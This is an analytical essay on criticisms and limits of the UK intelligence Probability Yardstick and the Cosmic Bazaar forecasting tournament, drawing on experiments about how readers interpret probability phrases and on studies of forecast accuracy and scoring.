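# Criticisms and limits of the UK Probability Yardstick and Cosmic Bazaar

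## What the Yardstick and Cosmic Bazaar are, and the case for them

The Probability Yardstick is the official scale that British intelligence analysts use to express how likely something is. It ties seven set phrases, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", to approximate ranges of probability. Cosmic Bazaar was an online forecasting tournament for British officials, which began in April 2020 and has reportedly since closed. Players estimated the probability of future events and competed for accuracy. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for intelligence analysts across government, ran both. PHIA heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts and is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council.

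People disagree about whether readers understand the phrases as analysts mean them, how accurate the forecasts are, and whether ministers and senior officials used them. The British government has published little on these questions, so most of the evidence comes from the United States, Canada and laboratory experiments. The case for the tools, which begins with Iraq, is better documented.

### Iraq and the language of doubt

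In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the group of senior officials who approve intelligence assessments for ministers. Britain joined the American-led invasion the following March, but later searches found no significant stockpiles. Lord Butler then led an inquiry into the intelligence. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually known as the Butler Review, concluded that warnings in the JIC's papers about the thinness of the evidence were missing from the dossier. Readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

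The committee also found problems in the JIC's own papers. Witnesses said that ministers were not helped by papers that argued "on the one hand" and "on the other", so the JIC summarised its view in a few agreed Key Judgements. By convention, it did not state how confident it was in them. A careful drafter had to convey doubt through the choice of verb, writing that the intelligence "indicates" something instead of "shows" it, and a busy reader could easily miss the difference. Some Key Judgements also lacked caveats that appeared elsewhere in the same paper.

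In the years before the Iraq war, for example, JIC papers moved between "possibly" and "probably" on whether Iraq had plague as a weapon, although little new intelligence had come in and most of that was historical or unconvincing. Because neither word had an agreed meaning, readers could not tell how much the assessment had changed with each move, if at all.

Given all this, Butler's remedy was mild. The Committee of Privy Counsellors noted that US intelligence estimates sometimes included degrees of confidence and notes of dissent, and asked the JIC to state serious limitations next to its Key Judgements. But the Committee did not want any convention on language to be binding, and recommended only that the intelligence community look again at the conventions it had. A fixed scale for the whole community goes further than anything the Committee asked for.

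PHIA came out of a different part of the review, where Butler suggested making analysis a specialism with its own promotion prospects. In its reply, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), the UK government created a "Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis" to advise on recruitment, careers and analytical method, and to develop training. Separately, the head of the JIC's drafting staff reissued the guidance on wording, and JIC papers gained an "Assessment Base" box describing how much intelligence lay behind them.

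The second inquiry, the Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016. It found that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons or still trying to build nuclear ones, and that the JIC should have made this clear to Blair. Two of Chilcot's lessons bear directly on the Yardstick. Officials should describe accurately how robust the evidence is and say explicitly how likely events are. The dossier had stated, for instance, that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within one to two years if it obtained fissile material and other essential components from abroad, but it did not address how likely Iraq was to obtain them.

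Chilcot drew these lessons for the rare occasions when a government uses JIC material in public, not for the papers ministers read in private. Still, the lessons separate the same two kinds of uncertainty that PHIA now keeps apart. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, describes PHIA's current standards as a formal version of the principles in both inquiries. This seems right for the standards in general, but the Yardstick has earlier origins. According to Defence Intelligence (2023), Ministry of Defence analysts developed a common scale in the early 2000s, and the rest of the community now uses an updated form. The Chilcot inquiry may have strengthened the argument for the Yardstick, but it came too late to have started it.

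### The seven bands and the confidence rating

The current bands appear in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published in March of that year.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
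| Likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The Yardstick's bands have deliberate gaps between them, so none covers 7% or 22%. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. No band contains 50%, so analysts have no phrase for exactly even odds. The bands also differ in width. "Likely" spans twenty percentage points, while "remote chance" and "almost certain" cover about five each. "Realistic possibility" means that an event will probably not happen, though the phrase might sound encouraging.

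PHIA says the Yardstick uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. If an analyst writes "55%", readers may suppose that somebody calculated it, and may care about the difference between 55% and 60% even when the evidence cannot support that distinction. "Likely" implies less precision, and the Yardstick ties it to a range of numbers to stop readers from interpreting it however they like.

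PHIA's other argument is that analysts who are free to choose any wording can avoid committing themselves. Its example is "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which gives no probability for X and is compatible with almost any probability for Y, so the analyst can't be shown to be wrong. An analyst who has to choose between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" must first decide what they think, and a colleague can then disagree with them. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, because it holds even if the reader never looks at the scale.

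In the Common Analytical Standards that accompany the Yardstick, PHIA (2025) also asks that judgements be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability (a likelihood in words) and a timeframe. Analysts who use other probability language should explain what it means. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023), every member of the profession who does all-source assessment, which combines secret and open information, will be using the Yardstick. Defence Intelligence also uses its vocabulary in the public updates on the war in Ukraine that it posts on Twitter.

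PHIA also claims that the Yardstick "ensures that readers understand a judgement as the analyst intends". It adds that academic research informed the choice of terms and ranges, and that they match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Unlike the argument about false precision, this is a factual claim about readers that experiments can test.

Besides a probability, a judgement has an analytical confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which describes how sound and stable the judgement's basis is. For example, a fair die landing on six and a coup attempt this year by officers in a little-known army might both be "highly unlikely", with two old reports as the only evidence about the coup. More information about the die would not change its probability, but one good source inside the army could overturn the estimate for the coup. A minister deciding whether to pay for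 contingency plans would want to know how easily new evidence could change the estimate.

Analysts set the rating using a PHIA evaluation tool that covers the information they had, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state what uncertainty remains, its effect and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. This is close to what Butler wanted next to the Key Judgements.

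### How Cosmic Bazaar worked

The fullest public description of the tournament is The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), published a year after the launch. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used a website to make forecasts on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date, or how far covid-19 infections would fall. Between 30 and 40 questions were live at any time. Players could use only publicly available information, and the site ranked them by accuracy.

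By April 2021 Cosmic Bazaar had collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries. That averages about eight forecasts each, and only around 200 people forecast regularly. In February 2023 INFER (2023), a crowd forecasting programme that supports the US government, put the total at 2,000 forecasters when it announced a collaboration with Cosmic Bazaar. The two platforms would post identical questions on topics such as biofuels and artificial intelligence and compare the answers.

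Cosmic Bazaar was a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities directly and the organisers combine the answers. In a prediction market, people instead trade, for money or points, on what will happen. The case for combining answers goes back to the statistician Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 on a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a county fair. The median of nearly 800 guesses was within 1% of the truth. Different people know different useful things, and mistakes in different directions tend to cancel. Mistakes that everyone shares do not cancel, which is one reason to want a varied crowd.

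Several design choices served that end. Forecasts were anonymous so, according to The Economist, a junior data scientist could contest a veteran ambassador's predictions regardless of rank. Players could read each other's reasoning and vote up comments they found perceptive, and experts gave seminars on the topics. Because the system was unclassified, officials could log in from home or abroad. The prizes were virtual badges and branded notebooks.

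The organisers had three aims. The first, modelled on an American intelligence tournament whose best performers became known as "superforecasters", was to find people who consistently forecast well and could help with hard questions in a crisis. The second was "cognitive diversity", meaning views from outside Britain's fairly small pool of full-time analysts. The third was to expose blind spots while covid-19 was taking up so much of the government's attention. The Economist reports, for example, that in October 2020 the answers to a question on Mozambique suggested a greater risk of jihadist activity than people had thought. Others in government then looked more closely, and the warning later proved right.

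That illustrates the tournament's purpose well, but a single success does not show how many warnings came to nothing. Charlie Edwards's remark that the top 20 or so competitors were "incredibly accurate" calls for similar caution. Edwards trained British analysts at the time and was PHIA's director by 2023, so was well placed to know but hardly neutral. The scores are not public, as a former intelligence officer notes in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*.

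### What counts as accurate

A single probability forecast is hard to mark right or wrong. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they may still have been correct, since such events should fail to happen 30% of the time. One of the two standard ways to deal with this is to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should have happened.

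Calibration is not enough by itself. If 30% of the events on a list will happen, a forecaster who gives each event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which events will happen.

The other measure is the Brier score, which Cosmic Bazaar's players followed obsessively. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Somebody who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster has to score below 0.25 to show any skill.

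Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, players can expect the lowest, and so best, score by giving the probability they believe. A bolder forecast helps only when they have grounds for it. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a player who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. A player who exaggerates to 90% does slightly better when the event happens but scores 0.81 when it does not, and can expect 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

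Analysts use the Yardstick to communicate judgements they have already reached by other means, while Cosmic Bazaar was used to produce judgements and then score them. PHIA discouraged numbers in written assessments but ran a tournament in which officials had to supply them. Its objection is to what a reader may infer from "55%", and that concern does not apply to scoring. Scoring requires a single number, which a Yardstick phrase does not supply. If a "likely" event happens, the Brier score could be anything from about 0.06 to 0.20, depending on where in the band the analyst's real opinion lay.

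Success with one tool is therefore not evidence that the other works. Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters could have been well calibrated even if ministers misread the word "unlikely" in their briefing papers.

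## Whether readers understand the Yardstick's words as analysts mean them

PHIA claims that its terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, given the context in which they appear. One way to check this is to ask many people what probability each phrase suggests to them and see whether the typical answer falls within PHIA's range for that phrase.

### What people take the phrases to mean

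The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski used an online quiz to study how people interpret probability phrases. Players compared phrases in pairs, then gave each of 19 phrases a probability between 0 and 100%. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that over 5,000 people took part and made more than 150,000 judgements. The largest open dataset Kucharski had previously found covered just over a hundred people.

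Players disagreed most about "realistic possibility". Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from Kucharski's data that the median answer was 60% and the middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%. PHIA's band for the phrase is about 40% to just under 50%. So the typical player took the phrase to mean that an event would probably happen, but British analysts use it to mean that the event probably won't.

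PHIA gives "Y might happen" as an example of wording to avoid, and the quiz supports that advice. The middle 80% of answers for "might happen" ran from 15% to 60%. But answers for "realistic possibility", which is one of the Yardstick's own terms, varied even more, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20.5 percentage points against 17.7 for "might happen".

Part of the trouble may be that "realistic possibility" sounds positive. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on how wording directs attention to reasons why something will or won't happen. In one experiment it describes, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had given the two phrases the same probabilities. "Realistic possibility" probably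 has a similar effect, since it also directs attention towards the event happening.

Among the quiz's other results, the median answers for "remote chance" (5%), "likely" (75%), "highly likely" (90%) and "almost certain" (95%) were within PHIA's bands, though each was at the edge. The median for "unlikely" was 20%, below PHIA's 25–35%, and the median for "highly unlikely" was 5%, below PHIA's 10–20%.

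The BBC's *How likely is ‘likely’?* (2026) notes that the quiz's sample was self-selecting, and people who enjoy a quiz about probability are not a cross-section of the public. About two-fifths said they lived in the UK, and the group was highly educated. This may not matter much, because Kucharski found that nationality and education made only small differences to the answers.

A more serious limitation is that players saw the phrases on their own, while PHIA's claim is about phrases in context. Readers give the same word different numbers depending on, for example, how severe the consequences would be, so a paragraph about a terrorist attack could raise or lower the number they give. The quiz is good evidence that "realistic possibility" was a poor choice of phrase, but much weaker evidence about how often it has misled a minister.

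### An older scale, and how analysts read it

People who write assessments also disagree about what the words mean. According to the BBC, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent wrote in 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent meant about 65%, but a committee chairman took it to mean much less. When Kent asked the team behind such reports, he found that they had meant very different numbers.

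Britain has since assigned numerical ranges to these words, but the ranges have changed. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) examined an earlier scale from Defence Intelligence. On that scale "realistic possibility" meant 25–50%, so it covered a 30% chance, which is "unlikely" on the Yardstick. "Unlikely" meant 15–20%, which is now "highly unlikely". An official who learned the old scale, or who compares an old paper with a new one, could easily misread these terms.

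Ho and colleagues also tested whether the old bands matched analysts' intuitions. They asked 34 Canadian military intelligence analysts to rate how well each percentage from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, fitted each of eight phrases. They built a new scale from the average ratings, setting each boundary where one phrase began to fit better than its neighbour. Then they counted how many of the readings given by 27 British intelligence analysts in a similar task fell inside each scale's bands.

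The British analysts' readings fell inside Defence Intelligence's bands 56% of the time and inside the new bands 79% of the time. For "probably", only 24% of readings fell within the official band of 55–70%, and the average reading was about 79%.

The improvement from 56% to 79% is less impressive than it looks. The new bands are mostly wider and leave no gaps, so they would contain more answers even if they were no better centred. A second method of setting the boundaries, which used only each analyst's best-fitting percentage, reached just 58%. The group was also small, with 27 analysts.

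Still, this study contains the best evidence for PHIA's claim, because the current Yardstick looks a lot like the new scale. Where a scale used "very likely" or "very unlikely", the table shows "highly likely" or "highly unlikely" instead.

| Phrase | Old Defence Intelligence scale | Current Yardstick (approximate) | Scale built from Canadian analysts' ratings | Quiz median (middle 80% of answers) |
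|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | below 10% | above 0% to 5% | 0–10% | 5% (1–20%) |
| Highly unlikely | below 10% | 10–20% | 10–20% | 5% (1–20%) |
| Unlikely | 15–20% | 25–35% | 20–40% | 20% (5–30%) |
| Realistic possibility | 25–50% | 40% to below 50% | not included | 60% (25–80%) |
| Likely or probable | 55–70% | 55–75% | 50–80% | 75% (60–85%) |
| Highly likely | 75–85% | 80–90% | 80–90% | 90% (75–95%) |
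| Almost certain | above 90% | 95% to below 100% | 90–100% | 95% (90–99%) |

Six of the Yardstick's seven bands fit inside the corresponding Canadian ones. PHIA does not name the academic research that informed its choices, so the resemblance could be a coincidence, but the Yardstick's use of these phrases is at least close to that of some analysts. PHIA's claim, however, is about readers. The exception is again "realistic possibility". The Canadian scale uses "even chance" for 40–50%, and "about even" was the phrase Kucharski's players agreed on most.

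### Whether printing the scale helps

A defender of the Yardstick could reply that readers don't have to guess what its words mean. PHIA includes the scale in intelligence assessments, so a minister who is unsure about "realistic possibility" can look it up, which Kucharski's players could not do. If ministers do look it up, how everyone else understands the words hardly matters.

Wintle and colleagues tested this reply with the US intelligence community's scale, which also has seven bands. Their 924 participants were members of the public, 53% of them Australian and 8% British. Each read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's authors had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the sentences with no guide, with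 a link to the full table, with a pop-up showing the range when they hovered over the phrase, or with the range in brackets after the phrase.

The main measure was how far a participant's range overlapped with the official one. If somebody took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale defined it as 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. With no guide, the average overlap was 32%. The link to the table raised it only to 39% and the pop-up to 40%, but numbers in brackets raised it to 66%. Participants' best estimates fell inside the official range 59% of the time with no guide, 64% with the table and 82% with numbers in brackets.

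The table did so little partly because many people ignored it. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. Even among those who clicked, the overlap was only 44%. A scale inside a British assessment is easier to consult than one behind a link, so these figures may understate how much such a scale helps. But the participants' only task was to interpret the phrases, and a minister with many other papers to read has less reason to check the scale.

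The overlap measure wrongly penalises readers who give a range narrower than the official band. If the band is 40–60%, a reader who answers 45–55% has understood the phrase but scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data without this penalty. Agreement rose in every group, but it was still higher when the sentence included numbers.

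Mandel and Irwin then ran an experiment in which everyone saw the scale first (*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, 2021). They analysed the answers of 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada and used NATO's scale, where "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants could look at the scale again before answering, but not while answering. They then read an analyst's forecast that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

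Among people who had seen the full scale and then read a forecast in words alone, 40% gave a best estimate inside the correct band. Adding the numerical range raised this to 69%, whether or not the word was kept, so the improvement came from the numbers. With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50%, which means that many people did not understand whether the forecast put the chance above or below 50%.

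That last result is so bad that the set-up probably contributed to it. The forecast was about *half* of the civilians, which may have suggested 50% to people, and 37% of the words-only group gave an answer within a percentage point of that. When the researchers excluded those people, the medians moved into the correct bands, though the answers were still less extreme than those of people who had read only numbers. The 69% is also a little alarming, because the sentence those participants read included the correct range, and nearly a third still gave an estimate outside it.

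Ho and colleagues analysed how people in the UK interpreted sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own probability scale. Participants had access to the scale, but their best estimates fell inside its bands only 27% of the time. The panel's bands are unusually strict ("very likely" means over 90%), so readers' estimates would probably match the Yardstick's bands more often.

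None of these experiments used the Yardstick or tested ministers. But they all found that readers do not reliably understand the words as intended when the scale is elsewhere in the document, and that putting numbers beside the words helps a lot. PHIA's statement that the Yardstick "ensures" understanding is therefore too strong.

### What broad bands leave out

Suppose a minister knows the Yardstick by heart. Some information is still missing, because the analyst has swapped a probability for a band.

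The gaps between the bands probably cause few problems in practice. People tend to think in steps of five percentage points, and the Yardstick has a phrase for every such value between 0% and 100% except 50%. More than half of the estimates in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five.

The width of the bands matters more. Suppose a £60m measure is certain to prevent a possible £100m loss and has no other benefits. It is worth buying only if the probability of the loss is above 60%, because only then is the expected saving more than £60m. An analyst reports that the loss is "likely", meaning 55–75%. At 55% the government would spend £60m to save an expected £55m, and at 75% it would save an expected £75m. So a minister who understands the word exactly as PHIA intends still can't tell whether to buy the measure.

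This happens only when the break-even point falls inside the band. If the measure cost £40m, "likely" would be enough to justify it. But there are many decisions, and some will depend on the difference between two probabilities that the same phrase covers. The same problem arises in the lowest band, where "remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in ten thousand.

Misunderstanding gets worse when readers combine judgements. Suppose two countries are each "likely" to back a set of sanctions, their decisions are independent, and the sanctions need both. The probability that both agree is between 0.55 × 0.55 and 0.75 × 0.75, or about 30% to 56%, which runs from "unlikely", through "realistic possibility", to "likely". A reader who sees "likely" twice may well assume that the sanctions are likely too, but if each country has a 65% chance of agreeing, the chance that both do is only 42%.

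The Yardstick's broad bands can do harm because analysts may be able to make finer distinctions. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that people forecasting events of the kind intelligence analysts study can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than the Yardstick's seven. They also cite research by Friedman and colleagues, based on a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, to support the view that verbal probabilities can make predictions less accurate. Adding more phrases would not necessarily solve this, because readers might struggle to remember them or tell them apart.

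### Would numbers mislead?

The experiments above measure whether people recover the probability an analyst meant. They do not directly test PHIA's argument that numbers give a false impression of precision, because a reader could recover the probability perfectly and still trust it too much.

However, PHIA's objection is to single figures. "Likely (55–75%)" is no more precise than the scale that already appears in the assessment, and putting the range in brackets helped readers most in Wintle's experiment. If PHIA is content for readers to see the range in a table, it is hard to see why the same range would be falsely precise in a sentence.

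Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, between 2004 and 2011, an official named Barnes promoted adding a score out of ten to verbal probabilities, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first, for much the same reason PHIA gives. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and that people paid more attention to the judgements. Because this is his own account of a reform he promoted, it is better evidence that analysts can work with numbers than that the numbers improved decisions.

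Mandel and Irwin make a better objection to brackets. In "likely (55–75%)" the range defines the word, but a reader may take it for the analyst's margin of error on this particular event. They would rather drop the words and let analysts give a numerical probability or range that fits the case. They cite several earlier studies which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words.

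Mandel and Irwin acknowledge that readers can draw different conclusions from the same range, often ones that suit what they already believe. In their experiment, people less comfortable with numbers did worse, but this is a weak argument for the Yardstick because they also had more trouble applying the verbal scale.

For the £60m measure, a range specific to the event would be more useful than a phrase. If the analyst's range were 65–75%, the minister should pay. If the evidence supported nothing narrower than 50–80%, the minister would learn that the intelligence does not settle the question and might ask what it would cost to find out more before spending the money.

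## How accurate the forecasts are, and for which events

Cosmic Bazaar ranked its players by accuracy, so PHIA must know how well they did, but it has kept the results private. The questions it shared with the American platform INFER, which closed in January 2024, could have given outsiders some evidence. INFER had announced that the two teams would look at where their forecasters agreed and disagreed, but the leaderboard it put online covers only its own users and does not compare them with the British forecasters. The top 20 users had each answered at most six questions, which would in any case be too few to show which crowd was better.

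Analysts' written judgements are not scored automatically, so someone has to go back and check them. In *Assessing Assessments*, published in the RAF's journal in 2016, Hetherington and Dear, both serving intelligence specialists, complained that British military intelligence did not do this. They quoted a former military intelligence officer, Sean Ryan, who said that exercises marked students mainly on delivery and plausibility, and rarely on whether they were right. They wanted an independent team to go through the electronic records of operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and count how often the predictions had come true. The article is older than Cosmic Bazaar, and practice may have changed since. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

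### A forecast nobody can score

Some judgements are worded in a way that makes them impossible to check. Hetherington and Dear give the example of the terrorism threat level, one of the few British intelligence predictions that the public sees. At the time it stood at "severe", which MI5 defined as meaning that an attack was highly likely. On the Defence Intelligence scale then in use, "highly likely" meant 75–85%, but MI5 did not say what period the prediction covered.

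If the "severe" level referred to the next 24 hours, Britain should have been attacked on about three days out of four since 2014, which it plainly was not. If it referred to the next ten years, a single attack in that time would have been enough to confirm it. If it had no deadline, no number of years without an attack could have shown it to be wrong. The level below, "substantial", meant that an attack was "a strong possibility", a phrase that did not appear on the scale. Hetherington and Dear suspected that risk aversion influenced the levels more than forecasting did.

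Police forces and stadium owners also use the threat level to decide how careful to be, and a rough ranking may be good enough for that. Still, adding "within the next six months" would take little effort and make the judgement testable. PHIA already asks analysts for a timeframe in its current standards.

### What PHIA could publish

The government has good reasons to keep individual forecasts secret. Publishing the questions would show foreign governments what British officials are worried about, and publishing a 30% chance that an ally's government will fall could cause a diplomatic row. Officials may also be less candid if they expect their forecasts to be published. Protecting sources is a weaker reason for secrecy in Cosmic Bazaar, whose players used only public information, than in assessments that draw on secret reports.

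PHIA could still publish aggregate results, including the number of questions resolved, a calibration table, and average Brier scores by broad topic and length of forecast. The law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to assess its past forecasts at least once a year, which it does in its *Forecast evaluation report*. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) contains a similar assessment. Both bodies already publish their forecasts, though, so publishing the scores reveals less than it would for PHIA.

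Forecasts that use the Yardstick's words can still be scored for accuracy. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) proposed that American agencies log each judgement and treat a phrase as the midpoint of its band. On the British scale, "likely" would count as 65%. Agencies could also check, without using numbers, whether "likely" events happened more often than "unlikely" ones. An official had once objected that two decades of American estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser replied that four people could keep up if each checked one a day. Allowing for weekends, it would take about five, which is still a small team.

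The resistance may have more to do with culture. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many American intelligence officials prefer critical review of an analysis to measuring its accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this hurts the agencies. For example, when Congress questioned the agencies about the Arab Spring, which few people had foreseen, they had no record of their other forecasts to show for comparison.

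### What Canadian analysts achieved

The best evidence about working analysts comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Barnes had promoted the use of probabilities out of ten in the analysts' unit. These probabilities stayed in internal versions of the reports, and the published study's examples omit country names, so the study is a good model for what Britain could release.

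The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting every event at the overall rate at which the events happened would have given a worse score of 0.24. Their main fault was caution, especially on questions that mattered more to policymakers. The correction that best fitted the data raised a forecast of 75% to about 90%. If British analysts are also too cautious, which only British scores could show, a minister should treat "likely" as a somewhat higher probability than the Yardstick gives it.

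These results leave out about a fifth of the forecasts that gave a number, because they were worded too vaguely to judge clearly whether the event had happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, calls the tension between precise questions and useful ones the rigour–relevance trade-off. Mandel and Barnes also excluded forecasts that used words such as "could" without a number. When they put either group back, using rough assumptions, the average score stayed below 0.1.

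The questions may have been easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) points out that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analyst was at least 90% sure and right. Experts classed 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the events, when outcomes tend to look more obvious than they were. Even a correct forecast can give false comfort. If an analyst correctly forecasts that Chinese and Japanese forces won't have a fatal clash by a certain date, the question may look easy, although one trigger-happy junior officer could have changed the answer.

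In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. Accuracy was again very good, and it was as good for the key judgements as for the rest. They took this equal accuracy as evidence against the objection that easy topics explained the results. It does suggest that the analysts weren't raising their scores with trivial forecasts, but important questions can also have obvious answers, so the objection still partly holds.

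### The American tournament and the 30% claim

Cosmic Bazaar was modelled on a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it with thousands of volunteers who gave probabilities for over 500 events. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) say that their methods made intelligent lay people 30% more accurate than professional analysts, even when the analysts had classified information. People who want governments to run forecasting tournaments often repeat this figure.

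In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined the claim that volunteer forecasters were more accurate than analysts. The study behind the claim found a gap of about 35%, but it combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where more confident traders carried more weight. The volunteers stated probabilities, and an algorithm then gave more weight to those with good records and made several other adjustments. In a fairer comparison, the volunteers' lead was 10% and was not statistically significant.

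How forecasts are combined matters this much because a plain average wastes information. Suppose five people each give an event a 70% chance, each based on a different piece of evidence. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all five pieces would be surer. So the project's algorithm could push the average towards 0 or 100%. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, and squaring both numbers gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. According to Mellers and colleagues, their algorithm beat a simple average by as much as 60%.

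A good combined score from Cosmic Bazaar might therefore be partly due to the arithmetic used to combine the forecasts, which PHIA could also apply to its own analysts' forecasts. The case for looking for talented individuals is stronger. The volunteers in the disputed comparison seem to have come from the project's wider pool, so it was not a test of superforecasters alone. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the top 2% each year, stayed accurate across hundreds of new questions, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky.

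Even the 10% figure is for a market, not the written assessments that ministers read. Stastny and Lehner tried to compare the two in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018) by asking American analysts what probabilities the reports implied. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate. But Mandel noticed in a commentary on their study, *Too soon to tell* (2019), that the probabilities the analysts found in the reports closely tracked what they already believed. If they were reading their own opinions into the text, the comparison may not have measured the reports' accuracy at all.

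The tournament also gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by using broad bands like the Yardstick's. Mellers and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of its band on the seven-band American scale. This worsened untrained forecasters' average Brier score by only 0.5%, but superforecasters' by 6.1%.

### Distant events

The Canadian and American results mostly concern events less than a year away. Tetlock had earlier tested nearly 300 experts over longer periods, and Arc Digital reports that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Tetlock and Mellers add that the results were worst among people who had strong theories and did not feel accountable for their forecasts, so the length of the forecast period was not the only problem. Mandel and Barnes found no difference in how well analysts told likely from unlikely events between deadlines more than six months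 away and shorter ones, but few of the forecasts looked beyond a year.

How fast accuracy declines must also depend on the subject. It is easier to predict whether a stable monarchy will still have a monarch in ten years than what oil will cost next spring. According to Arc Digital, Cosmic Bazaar was meant to improve long-range forecasting in particular, but it opened in April 2020 and so could not score a five-year forecast before April 2025.

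### Rare events

If an analyst gives each of a series of independent disasters a 5% chance and none of them happens, a critic needs at least 59 such forecasts to say that 5% was too high. Statisticians usually reject a claim if, were it true, results like these would turn up less than 5% of the time. The chance that none of *n* such disasters happens is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. To reject a claim of 1%, the critic needs 299 forecasts.

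If the true chance of each of the 59 disasters is 1%, there is still a 45% chance that at least one happens, and the critic could then not rule out 5%. Real disasters are also not usually independent, since coups in neighbouring countries can share a cause. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the best team of AI forecasters statistically level with human professionals. AI forecasters could answer more questions, but there would be no more disasters to test them on.

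The Brier score also barely penalises this kind of mistake. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Forecasting 5% for a 1% risk adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the expected score, as does forecasting 54% for an even chance, and neither error would be noticed in a tournament.

The difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of disaster might matter to a minister. If the disaster would cost £10bn, the expected loss is £100m at 1% and £500m at 5%, so a £300m programme that prevented it would be worth the money at 5% but not at 1%. "Remote chance" covers both probabilities, so an analyst who uses the Yardstick correctly cannot tell the minister which one applies.

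Friedman and Zeckhauser describe another scoring method, which takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It still rewards honesty, and it penalises the mistake about the 1% risk nearly eight times as much as the mistake about the even chance. PHIA could use it for questions about unlikely events, but would still need a great many such questions.

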